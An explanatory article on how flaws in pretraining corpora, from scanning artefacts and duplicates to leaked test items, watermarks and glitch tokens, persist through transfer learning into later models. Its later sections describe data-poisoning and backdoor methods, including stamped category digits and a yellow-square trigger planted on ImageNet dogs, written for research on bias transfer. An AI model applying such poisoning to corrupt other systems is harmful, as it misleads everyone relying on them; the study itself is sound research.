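# Cleaning Pretraining Data: How Flaws in a Corpus Reach Later Models, and Whether to Remove Them Before or After Training

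## Pretraining, transfer and the kinds of flaw a corpus can contain

Developers now build most machine-learning systems for text and images in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, a developer trains a large network on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text or images gathered for breadth rather than for any one use. Then the developer, or more often somebody else, adapts the network to a particular job, such as screening job applications or answering customers' questions. Pretraining is expensive and happens once, while adaptation is cheap and many people can do it with the same pretrained network. Any flaw the network picks up from the corpus can reappear in all their systems, including those of people who never had access to the corpus.

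### What a model learns in pretraining

Pretraining on text needs no human labels, because the text supplies the right answers. One method hides a word and has the model guess it from the words on both sides. Given "she poured the ___ into a cup", for example, the model should put a high probability on "tea". Google's BERT, released in 2018, learned this way. The GPT models instead learn to predict the next word from the words before it. Both methods actually work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After each guess, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. The model learns whatever improves its guesses, which can include both the rules of grammar and an advertising slogan that recurs thousands of times.

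There are three common ways to pretrain a network on images. In the oldest, people label each photograph with a category and the network learns to output that label. The second needs no labels. A program makes two altered copies of a photograph, by cropping it or shifting its colours, and the network learns to encode the two copies similarly. The third matches images to captions. CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learned from 400 million captioned pictures to encode each picture close to its own caption and far from the others. It can then classify a new picture without further training by checking whether the picture is closer to "a photo of a duck" or "a photo of a sparrow".

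"Encode" here means turning an input into a representation, a vector of numbers that later layers of the network, or other models, use as input. Early text representations were word embeddings, which gave each word one fixed vector, often of 300 numbers. The word "bank" therefore had the same vector whether it meant the side of a river or a place to keep money. BERT and related models replaced these with vectors that depend on the surrounding sentence, as Anoop, Gangan and colleagues (2022) recount in *Towards an Enhanced Understanding of Bias in Pre-trained Neural Language Models*.

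### Ways of reusing a pretrained model

Transfer learning means adapting a model trained on one body of data to a different task, usually with much less data. The pretrained model is called the source model, and the new task is the target task. The main methods differ in how much of the source model they can change.

Fixed-feature transfer freezes the pretrained network and trains only a new last layer on its representation. If the representation has 768 numbers and the task has two classes, that layer has about 1,500 weights. It can only reweight what the representation already contains. Full fine-tuning continues training all the weights on the target data, but developers usually take small steps for a short time, so the weights tend to stay close to their pretrained values.

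Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, sits between the two. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, and a rank-8 correction has only 65,536, roughly 0.4% as many. Prompting changes no weights. The user describes the task in words, perhaps with a few solved examples, and the model continues the text.

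### From word vectors to the inheritance claim

The worry about inherited flaws began with word embeddings, which many developers were already using in search engines and other products. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) examined a widely used set of word vectors trained on Google News. Differences between such vectors capture relations between words. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same result as subtracting "queen" from "king", or "homemaker" from "computer programmer". Ten crowd workers judged each of 150 "she" and "he" analogies generated from the vectors, and for 29 of them at least five workers saw a gender stereotype. Occupation words had a similar gender lean (a rank correlation of 0.81) in vectors that a different algorithm had produced from a web crawl, so the lean can't be due entirely to one corpus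 or one algorithm.

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, turned this into a general measurement. They started from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair one concept with another, and replaced reaction times with the closeness of word vectors. To test whether science words lean male, their Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) first gives each word a score:

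lean(word) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

It then subtracts the average lean of a set of arts words from the average lean of the science words, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the lean across both sets. A result of zero means no difference. According to Princeton University's *Biased bots*, the vectors came from 840 billion words of web text and reproduced the human pattern in every case the team tried. Words for flowers were closer to pleasant words than words for insects were, and European-American names were closer to them than African-American names were.

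Some of these associations are accurate. In *Language necessarily contains human biases*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Narayanan reported that the closeness of 50 occupation words to female words predicted the share of women in those jobs. He argued that an algorithm has no good way to tell such a fact from a prejudice, and that removing the association from the word vectors damages their meaning. This makes cleaning difficult, though some removals may take away nothing that a given application needs.

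By 2021 a handful of pretrained models had replaced word embeddings as the common starting point. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a Stanford report by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), gave them the name "foundation models" and noted that nearly all leading language systems descended from a few of them. Google's search engine, with some 4 billion users, already relied on BERT. The report's central warning was that all adapted models inherit the foundation model's defects. Elsewhere it makes the weaker claim that they "might inherit" its biases, and there it cites the word-embedding papers, which measured pretrained vectors, not fine-tuned systems. So in 2021 the claim was a plausible extrapolation. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named it the bias transfer hypothesis and tested it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

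### Five kinds of flaw

*On Catastrophic Inheritance of Large Foundation Models* (Chen, Raj and colleagues, 2024) sorts the flaws of pretraining corpora into low quality, skewed distribution and unethical content. A division into five kinds works better for deciding how to remove them.

An artefact is a regularity that comes from how people collected, processed or labelled the data rather than from what the data describe. Watermarks on stock photographs and boilerplate on web pages are examples. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which names a technique that does not exist. Software digitising two papers from the 1950s read across the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". A translation error from Farsi, in which the words for "vegetative" and "scanning"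 differ by one dot, later put the phrase into a few new papers. Given snippets of the original papers, GPT-3 consistently completed them with the nonsense term, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it, which led the researchers to suspect that it came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. But GPT-2 and BERT are also much smaller models, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the corpus from the effect of model size.

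Duplicates are a different problem, because each copy may be good text. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word passage of wedding-design advertising appeared 61,036 times in C4, a cleaned extract of Common Crawl. Repetition encourages memorisation, and over 1% of the unprompted output of a model trained on such data was copied from it. The passage also appeared 61 times in the part of C4 set aside for evaluation. Such overlap makes evaluation less reliable, because a model can score well by recalling text from training.

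Leaked test items are the extreme case of that overlap. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave a model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing past its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and the reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did so for 96% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, compared with 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base. When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. The adjusted score is harsh, because the model could surely have solved some of those problems without having seen them before, but the original ranking was still very unreliable.

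A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. For example, most photographs of ducks show water. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that, on a test set that places the same birds against land or sea backgrounds, CLIP recognised waterbirds 88.3% of the time over water and 70.1% over land. The background must account for the drop. Tests on natural photographs are harder to interpret because the animals themselves may differ between settings. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) examined a collection of animals in usual and unusual surroundings, and removing the background hardly changed the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two CLIP models. Spurious correlations also occur in text. Language models have named Toronto as the capital of Canada, an error that *Co-occurrence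 is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) attributes to how often the two names appear together.

Under-representation means that a corpus contains too little text from some groups of people or in some languages. Common Crawl is not a representative sample of the web, as the Mozilla Foundation points out, and people are not equally represented on the web either. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-3.5's accuracy on medical questions fell by about 18% when the questions were not in English. A shortage of non-English training text is a natural explanation, but it is an inference, because OpenAI has not published that model's corpus.

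The last kind is content that nobody wants a model to reproduce. Chen and colleagues point to reports that LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned images, contained hundreds of images of child sexual abuse, and that Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on it, could produce such material. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in its corpus to be useful to researchers who study it.

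### Why one cleaning method cannot suit them all

Filtering removes documents, images or tokens from a corpus before training, and it requires a way to identify them. A scanning error can be identified by a string of characters once somebody has noticed it. But a filter for "vegetative electron microscopy" would also delete the articles that explain the mistake, including, as Snoswell and colleagues observe, their own. Exact matching finds identical copies but misses the many web pages that differ only in a place name or a date. It works even less well for test items, which also reach training data through blog posts, teaching materials and solution write-ups, according to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026). *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that paraphrases and fragments of solutions can remain after every original question has been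 removed. Filtering also can't add the missing speakers of a language; it can only reduce the amount of text from everyone else.

Spurious correlations and stereotypes are the hardest case because there may be no bad document to find. A photograph of a duck on a pond, for example, has nothing wrong with it. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018) showed the same thing for text in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*. They estimated how removing each article from 20 years of the *New York Times* would change the WEAT score for science, arts and gender, then deleted sets of articles and retrained to check the estimates, which were very accurate. Removing the 10,000 articles that contributed most to the score, less than 1% of the corpus, cut it from 1.35 to 0.11 in one type of embedding. A filter for quality or abuse would keep all of the top articles, which were mainly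 reports on the work of male scientists and engineers, including obituaries and an article headed "60 New Members Elected to Academy of Sciences".

Counting suspicious word pairs would not have found all the influential articles either, since some of the most influential contained none of the science or arts words in the test. Raw counts can also point in the wrong direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues note that "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's sex only when it is unusual, yet the vector for "nurse" lies closer to "female". Brunet's result somewhat overstates how easily deleting articles removes bias. Many of the influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in the test's lists, and the vectors of rare words move easily, so part of the change in measured bias came from the test's sensitivity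 to those words.

### Where to intervene

Researchers studying word embeddings had already disagreed about how to handle bias. Brunet's method suggests pruning the corpus. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead edited the finished vectors, subtracting the component along a gender direction from words such as "nurse". Narayanan wanted to leave the representation unchanged and control how a system acts on it.

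With today's models, a flaw in the corpus can be removed before training, repaired in the model afterwards, or corrected during adaptation. Only the developer of the source model can clean the corpus, and they have to know what to look for before an expensive training run. Chen and colleagues argue that finding and removing every biased sample at this scale is expensive and technically impossible. Post-hoc repair, meaning any attempt to remove a flaw from a pretrained model, can wait until somebody notices the flaw, and it sometimes works. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that the later training that turns a language model into an assistant reduces some errors copied from the corpus, such as common misconceptions. But repair may also improve the model's behaviour without removing the underlying flaw. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can try to correct the flaw during adaptation,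 for instance with carefully chosen fine-tuning data, but they have to do it again for every new task, and it can work only if fine-tuning can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining.

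## How artefacts in the data become features of the representation

A network learns an artefact the same way it learns anything else. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, and any regularity that helps reduce the loss can end up in the representation. If a stamp in the corner of a photograph predicts the answer as well as the object in the middle does, relying on the stamp reduces the loss as much as relying on the object.

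### Why the easiest cue wins

In practice training often favours the stamp, and a small example shows why. Suppose a classifier has to tell photographs of cardboard cartons from photographs of other things, and every carton in the training set carries a seller's watermark while nothing else does. The classifier computes

score = w₁ × shape + w₂ × watermark

and outputs "carton" when the score is positive. The shape cue is +1 for a carton and −1 for anything else. The watermark is bolder, so it registers as +3 when it is there and −3 when it isn't. Both weights start at zero. At each step of gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, a weight changes in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the strength of its cue. So w₂ grows three times as fast as w₁. Because the watermark's own value is also three times as large, it contributes nine times as much to the score.

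As the scores grow, the error shrinks towards zero and both weights almost stop changing. By then a carton with a watermark scores +10 in suitable units, 9 of which come from the watermark. A carton without one scores 1 − 9 = −8, so the classifier confidently rejects it. A watermarked safe scores +8, so the classifier labels it a carton. The classifier makes no mistakes on its training data. Shape alone would have been enough to classify every photograph correctly, but the watermark had almost eliminated the error before the weight on shape had grown much.

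Salience is how strongly a cue registers in a network compared with the other cues in the input. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on the simplest cue that is good enough and leave more complicated cues undeveloped, even if those would work better on new data. Simplicity and salience usually go together, though a very faint watermark is simple without being salient. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (2021) describes a way to exploit both by stamping every image with its category number in handwritten digits. In ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 labelled categories, every Pembroke corgi would carry the number 263. A network can then score well in training by reading the digits, as long as the stamp is prominent enough. A blending parameter sets how visible the stamp is.

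The loss can't separate an accidental cue from a genuine one either. The training photographs are the same whether the seller goes on stamping cartons forever or stops next year, so no algorithm given only the photographs can determine whether the watermark is safe to use. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) credits Lin and colleagues (2022) with the result that identifying such cues without side information is impossible in general. Somebody has to supply that information, for example by labelling which images have a watermark or by editing it out of some of them.

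Researchers call the outcome a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to tiny signals from its handler and audience. *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* gives examples from text and images. In natural language inference, a model is given two sentences and must predict whether the second follows from the first. A model given only the second sentence still does much better than always guessing the most common answer, so the wording of that sentence must contain information about the label. In medical imaging, a model can rely on a hospital identifier or a property of the scanner, according to the review *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*.

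### The watermark on ImageNet's cartons

Chinese watermarks in ImageNet are associated with the category "carton", and networks trained on ImageNet use them to recognise cartons. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, tested VGG16, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on cartons and four categories that it tends to confuse with them: crates, envelopes, packets and safes. When they added Chinese watermarks to a quarter of the photographs that did not show cartons, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Only about a fifth of all the test photographs were altered, so accuracy on those must have dropped by roughly 30 percentage points. The drop should be smaller for other categories, because these four are the closest to cartons.

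The problem extends well beyond cartons. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, added a random string of seven characters to each of 998 ImageNet photographs and compared how 20 pretrained networks responded to the marked and unmarked versions. For every output they calculated an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked photograph produces a higher value than a randomly chosen unmarked one. An AUC of 0.5 means that the output does not react to the mark. Chinese characters gave high AUCs for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", categories that have nothing to do with writing. Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits gave lower AUCs, and the highest of these were for categories such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable cue. In GoogLeNet, 285 of the 1,000 outputs were sensitive to Chinese watermarks.

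A high AUC does not prove that the final prediction changes, since the output for the correct category may still be the largest. But Bykov and colleagues cite a study by Li and colleagues (2022) in which adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation images reduced performance by an average of 10.6%.

In transfer learning, developers usually discard the 1,000 output categories but keep the layer just before them, so artefacts in that layer are more worrying. In several networks, including DenseNet-161 and ResNet-18, individual neurons in that layer separated watermarked from unmarked photographs almost perfectly. Somebody who uses such a network to classify skin lesions or machine parts therefore starts with a detector for Chinese watermarks, whether or not their new classifier uses it.

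### Clever Hans effects without labels

In the carton example, the watermark helped predict a category label. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for the same effect in models pretrained without category labels. Their main tests used fixed-feature transfer, so any feature the new classifier used had to be in the frozen representation already.

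The first test was on PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP that its developers trained further on radiology images and their captions. The researchers used its representation to train a classifier that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined scans from a large US National Institutes of Health (NIH) archive with a smaller, more varied collection on GitHub. The NIH scans were all negative because they were collected before the pandemic, while the GitHub collection had 342 positive and 193 negative scans. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and on negative scans, was 88.6% overall. The classifier made no errors on the NIH scans, but on the GitHub scans alone its balanced accuracy was 75.2%, and it labelled 40% of the negative scans positive.

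To find out why, the researchers used BiLRP, a method that traces the similarity of two representations back to pairs of regions in the two images. PubMedCLIP encoded pairs of COVID-positive scans as similar largely because of their written annotations, not because of anything in the lungs. The finished classifier also relied on annotations. Those on the NIH scans, which made up most of the negative training examples, counted as evidence against COVID-19. COVID-negative scans from GitHub had different annotations, so the classifier often misclassified them as positive.

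The 40% figure rests on only 25 scans, of which 10 were false positives, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The pretrained model also isn't the only cause. All the positive training scans came from GitHub and 94% of the negative ones from the NIH, so a classifier could do well by recognising the source. The representation made one way of doing this easy, but even a representation that didn't encode written annotations might have let the classifier identify the source from differences in contrast or framing. The researchers combined the sources deliberately, to imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, when real teams were doing the same.

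The other tests used ordinary photographs from ImageNet, of eight kinds of truck and sixteen kinds of fish. The researchers compared CLIP with SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to encode altered copies of the same photograph similarly, and with a network trained on ImageNet's labels. For trucks, they stamped every test image with a logo like one that appears on photographs of garbage trucks. For fish, they kept only the photographs with people in them and reweighted the categories, so that the presence of a person no longer helped to identify the fish. The table gives each classifier's accuracy in per cent.

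| Pretrained model | Trucks, original | Trucks, logo added | Fish, original | Fish, with people | Fish, without people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0 | 80.5 | 86.5 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| SimCLR | 74.8 | 74.5 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 |
| Barlow Twins | 80.2 | 80.2 | 83.1 | 75.6 | 81.1 |
| Trained on labels | 83.8 | 83.2 | 86.2 | 84.2 | 81.9 |

The truck result is convincing. Only CLIP lost much accuracy, and 55% of its errors on the photographs with logos were trucks it misclassified as garbage trucks, compared with less than 15% for the other models. Removing the parts of CLIP that respond most to text brought its accuracy back to 85.0%. CLIP's drop in accuracy was modest, at 18 of 400 photographs.

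The fish results are less clear. Barlow Twins did much worse on photographs with people than on those without, as expected if people mislead it. But SimCLR did about equally badly on both, and the network trained on labels lost more accuracy on photographs without people, so part of the drop from the original figures must be due to which photographs are in each subset. The kinds of fish the networks wrongly chose are better evidence than their overall accuracy. On the photographs with people, over 70% of the errors of SimCLR and Barlow Twins were wrong guesses of one of the six kinds of fish that people most often hold up for the camera, such as tench and sturgeon, compared with 55% for the network trained on labels.

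Kauffmann and colleagues found a related weakness in systems that detect manufacturing defects by measuring how much a photograph differs from photographs of good products. One simple system, which compares images pixel by pixel, missed 4% of defects on the five products where it worked best. It missed 26% when the researchers switched to a better method of shrinking the images, which smooths away fine noise. The system's defect scores had depended partly on that noise, so cleaner images scored as less defective. A more sophisticated system built on a pretrained network also got worse, with its F1 score (a combined measure of missed defects and false alarms) falling from 0.92 to 0.85.

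### Does the method matter more than the data?

Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that these effects come less from the data than from the training method. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match different crops of the same photograph. A person in the centre tends to appear in both crops, so once the network encodes the person, it can match the crops, and little error remains to make it encode the fish. The weight on the carton's shape stopped growing for the same reason. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and writing in a picture often helps with that. If they are right, a developer could clean a corpus thoroughly and still get a representation dominated by the wrong features.

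The comparison between models can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because CLIP differs from the other two in both. It learned from captioned pictures on the web, while SimCLR and Barlow Twins learned from ImageNet. The network trained on labels isn't a neutral baseline either. ImageNet's labels include the trucks and fish used in the test, so pretraining had already penalised that network for confusing one fish with another. A proper test would hold the data fixed and change the method, or the other way round.

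*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) provides a test of the first kind, for artefacts that people can barely see. The researchers compressed photographs with one of six JPEG settings and trained a simple classifier to identify the setting from a frozen representation. Guessing would be right 17% of the time, but the classifier was right over 80% of the time with representations from some caption-matching models. Of the 47 models in the study, those that learn by matching altered copies of a photograph generally retained the least of this information. These traces can affect results. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then tested whether each model could match a photograph to its counterpart from the other camera. One model's score fell from nearly perfect to below 85%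 when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the query.

*Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* suggests that the difference between methods may come from augmentation, the random changes of colour and sharpness that copy-matching methods apply during training. A network can't use a cue that training keeps changing at random. In a test described in the paper's supplement, a caption-matching model was trained on the same captioned photographs with and without augmentation. Augmentation greatly reduced the traces of compression and other processing, and made those traces interfere less with object recognition. It reduced traces of the camera less consistently. The training method therefore matters even when the corpus stays the same. But augmentation doesn't explain everything, because SigLIP, another caption-matching model, was trained without heavy augmentation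 and still encodes less about JPEG settings than its relatives do.

One experiment suggests that a model's ability to read writing in images comes from its training data. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined LAION-2B, a public collection of some 2 billion captioned images. About 55% of the images contained writing, and about 15% of all caption words also appeared, spelled identically, in the picture. The researchers trained caption-matching models on different selections from this collection, keeping everything else unchanged. They tested how well each model read by rendering words on a blank background and calculating how similar the model scored each picture to the word itself. Models trained only on images with writing read best.

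A larger model in the same study was trained on 100 million pairs after every image in which software detected writing had been removed. It scored 0.163 for reading, compared with 0.317 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.368 for OpenCLIP, an open version trained on LAION-2B. General weakness doesn't explain the low reading score. The model's ImageNet accuracy was 52.6%, against 63.3% for CLIP, but a model trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs scored 0.268 for reading with an ImageNet accuracy of only 17.6%.

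The damage seems to come from captions that repeat the writing in an image, rather than from the writing alone. With 3 million image-caption pairs, a model trained on images containing writing that the captions did not repeat reached 19.3% accuracy on ImageNet, close to the 20.4% from a random selection of pairs. When at least 30% of the caption's words also appeared in the image, accuracy fell to 3.1%. Reading the text in an image helps a model match it to a caption only to the extent that the caption repeats that text, which depends on the corpus.

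So the claim that method outweighs data is too strong as a general statement. The training method determines which regularities can reduce the loss, but a model can only learn those that the corpus contains. LAION's curators had also used CLIP to choose which image-caption pairs to keep. Lin and colleagues found that painting over the writing in an image lowered CLIP's score for the pair by much more than painting over random areas did, so the selection favoured captions that repeat text in the image, and part of what looks like a flaw in the data came from an earlier model. Kauffmann and colleagues' explanation for the people in the fish photographs is plausible, but their experiment does not isolate it, because they did not retrain SimCLR with different cropping or on different photographs.

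How well filtering works depends on the artefact. Filtering out captions that repeat the writing in an image should work well. Filtering can't do much about traces left by compression or by cameras, because nearly every photograph on the web has been compressed and all of them came from some camera. Changing the augmentation is the better option there. Photographs of anglers holding sturgeon are also good data, and removing them would leave fewer sturgeon to learn from.

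Removing one cue can also lead a model to rely on another. If the cartons in the earlier example lost their watermarks but had all been photographed on the same warehouse floor, the model could use the floor instead, and a test for the watermark alone would miss this. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead models to exploit unknown ones, and *Peel, Don't Whack* notes that Li and colleagues (2023) observed this and named it the Whac-a-Mole effect.

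### From a scanning error to a language model

A language model predicts every token of its corpus, so it can learn an artefact that is predictable from the preceding words, even if the artefact doesn't correlate with any label. A very rare phrase can be predictable in this way if nothing else ever follows those words.

"Vegetative electron microscopy" probably entered language models this way. According to ZME Science, the two papers whose digitisation produced the phrase appeared in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Gizmodo, citing an investigation by Retraction Watch, identifies one as a 1959 paper on bacterial cell walls. The AI Incident Database dates the papers with the Farsi translation error to 2017 and 2019. By then the phrase was in several places on the web. The Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI* reports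 that Common Crawl supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens. Kevin Witzenberger, one of the researchers who traced the phrase, told Freethink that its absence from older models shows roughly when the error got in.

Snoswell and colleagues call the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" a "digital fossil". Their completion test is a good way to detect memorised text, but it doesn't show that a model treats the phrase as a real technique or would use it when answering an ordinary question about microscopes. Accounts also differ on where the error happened. Gizmodo reports that an AI system jumped between the columns, while Snoswell and colleagues say the mistake was made when the papers were digitised. If they are right, the phrase is in the corpus and a filter can find it, whereas a model that misread the columns itself would produce the phrase again even from a clean scan.

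### Glitch tokens

Some artefacts arise before a language model's training begins, when the developer chooses the tokens, usually with a procedure called byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single characters (strictly, bytes) and repeatedly joins the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches a set size (50,257 for GPT-2 and GPT-3). Any string that recurs often enough gets its own token, even if it is junk. One such string was " SolidGoldMagikarp", the username of a very frequent poster in a Reddit forum where people count upwards together, one number per post.

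Each token also gets a vector that starts out random, and the network learns to use it by training on text that contains the token. If the developer builds the vocabulary from one body of text and trains the model on another that leaves out the counting forum, " SolidGoldMagikarp" hardly ever appears in training. Its vector never acquires a useful meaning, and the later layers never learn what to do with it. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat this string, and it answered "distribute". Similar strings produced evasions or insults. Rumbelow and Watkins named such strings glitch tokens.

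In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Sander Land and Max Bartolo found undertrained tokens in many models, not only OpenAI's. These tokens typically made up about 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary. Because such tokens have unusual vectors, the researchers could pick out candidates from the weights alone and then check whether the model could repeat them.

Filtering can make this artefact worse. If a developer builds the vocabulary before cleaning the corpus, every junk string that the filter removes may leave behind a token that the model never learns. Building the vocabulary from the cleaned corpus largely avoids this. But many developers reuse an existing model's vocabulary and get its junk tokens, however clean their own corpus is.

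## Why a flaw can survive adaptation

Fine-tuning changes a model only through its errors on the target data. If a source model relies on a cue that never appears in those data, the cue causes no errors there, so training does nothing specific to reduce that reliance. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) made this argument for linear classifiers in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*. They call a flaw's survival through adaptation "bias transfer", and they then tested for it in real networks by planting a flaw in ImageNet.

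### Directions that training leaves alone

A linear classifier gives each input x a score, w · x, the weighted sum of its features. The logistic function σ converts the score into the probability that the label is 1 rather than 0. For a training example with label y, the gradient of the loss is

(σ(w · x) − y) × x

The part in brackets is a single number, the error on that example, so each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of a target example to the weights. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of target examples. This sum has no component in any direction orthogonal (at right angles) to all of them, so the weights keep their source values in those directions.

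Suppose the source weights are (1, 3) and every target input has the form (a, 0). The example (2, 0) with label 1 scores 2, which gives a probability of 0.88. The error is −0.12 and the gradient is (−0.24, 0). With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become (1.12, 3). The second component of every later gradient is also zero, so the second weight stays at 3.

If training ends with weights (2, 3), the input (−1, 0) scores −2, and the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 12%. Adding the second feature changes the input to (−1, 1), which raises the score to 1 and the probability to 73%. The second feature still shifts the score by 3, as it did in the source model. Held-out target data would not expose the problem, because the second feature is zero in those inputs too.

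When there are fewer target examples than input features, training a linear classifier on them always leaves its weights unchanged in some directions. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so training on 10,000 of them leaves the weights unchanged in at least 140,528 dimensions. Few real cues are exactly orthogonal to the target data, though. If a cue partly overlaps with the data, only the part outside the data's span is sure to survive.

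Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, prove a related result about where training ends up. If the target inputs all lie in a subspace and the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate converges to

final weights = a part fixed by the target data + the part of the initial weights orthogonal to the target data

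The source model therefore doesn't affect how the finished classifier treats inputs inside that subspace, but its weights, whether they encode something useful or harmful, still affect how the classifier treats inputs outside it.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained image models on altered versions of ImageNet and compared them with a model trained from scratch. The pretrained models did much better on test images that were upside down or had a tint absent from the training images. But when a tint in the training images was misleadingly correlated with the label, pretraining hardly helped. The theorem predicts this pattern, although the experiment measured inherited benefits rather than inherited flaws.

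Weight decay, which most training recipes include, does shrink the untouched weights. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the 3 in the example shrinks to 2.85 after 1,000 steps and takes almost 14,000 steps to halve. Fine-tuning on a small dataset usually stops long before that. However, the amount of shrinkage depends heavily on the settings. The settings Salman and colleagues used for photographs of cats and dogs would shrink an untouched weight in a linear model by about 0.01%. Their settings for faces, with a decay 200 times as strong, would shrink it by roughly 40%.

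Changing the target data is more effective. Suppose the second feature also appears in the target data equally often with each label. At weights (2, 3), the example (−1, 1) with label 0 has an error of 0.73, which pushes the second weight down. The example (1, 1) with label 1 has an error of only −0.007, so it barely pushes the weight back up. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, correct inherited biases this way, by changing the make-up of the fine-tuning set.

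### What changes in a deep network

In a network with several layers, the first layer's gradient is still built from the target inputs, so fine-tuning doesn't change that layer's response to a direction orthogonal to them (apart from weight decay). But it does change the later layers, which determine how that response affects the output. *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts* (2022) uses inputs orthogonal to every target example to prove that full fine-tuning can't eliminate all error in a two-layer linear network when there are too few examples. The proof guarantees that some error remains, but not that any particular flaw does. Fine-tuning on yellow flowers could change how a network treats a yellow square, even if no target image contains a square.

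*Optimal Representation Size* (2026) similarly notes that in full fine-tuning, gradient descent can rotate the part of the network that produces the representation, so the division between inherited directions and those outside them may not stay fixed. If the new output layer starts with small weights, though, the rest of the network may change little enough that treating the division as fixed is still a useful approximation.

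In fixed-feature transfer, developers discard the source model's last layer and train a new one, so a flaw can survive only in the frozen representation. If a yellow square shifts an image's representation in the same direction as a dog would, any new last layer that uses dog-like features will also respond to the square.

### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

The planted flaw was a variation on a backdoor attack. In the usual attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and relabels them all as one class, so that a model trained on them outputs that class whenever an image contains the trigger. Salman and colleagues put a yellow square on a fraction of ImageNet's dog photographs, which span 118 of its 1,000 categories, but left the labels unchanged. The square was therefore a spurious cue for dogs, and simplicity bias makes such a cue easy to learn.

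They trained one ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the altered photographs and another on the originals. Then they adapted both to target tasks with no yellow squares in the training data. The paper's collection of eleven target datasets ranges from 2,040 training photographs of flowers to 75,750 of food. To measure transfer, the researchers added the square to test images and calculated

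attack success rate = P(prediction is wrong with the trigger | prediction was right without it)

If a model classifies 900 images correctly and the square makes it misclassify 180 of them, the attack success rate is 20%. Any wrong answer counts, not just "dog". The square covers part of the picture, so even a model with no planted flaw can have a rate above zero. The meaningful figure is therefore the difference in rate between the two source models.

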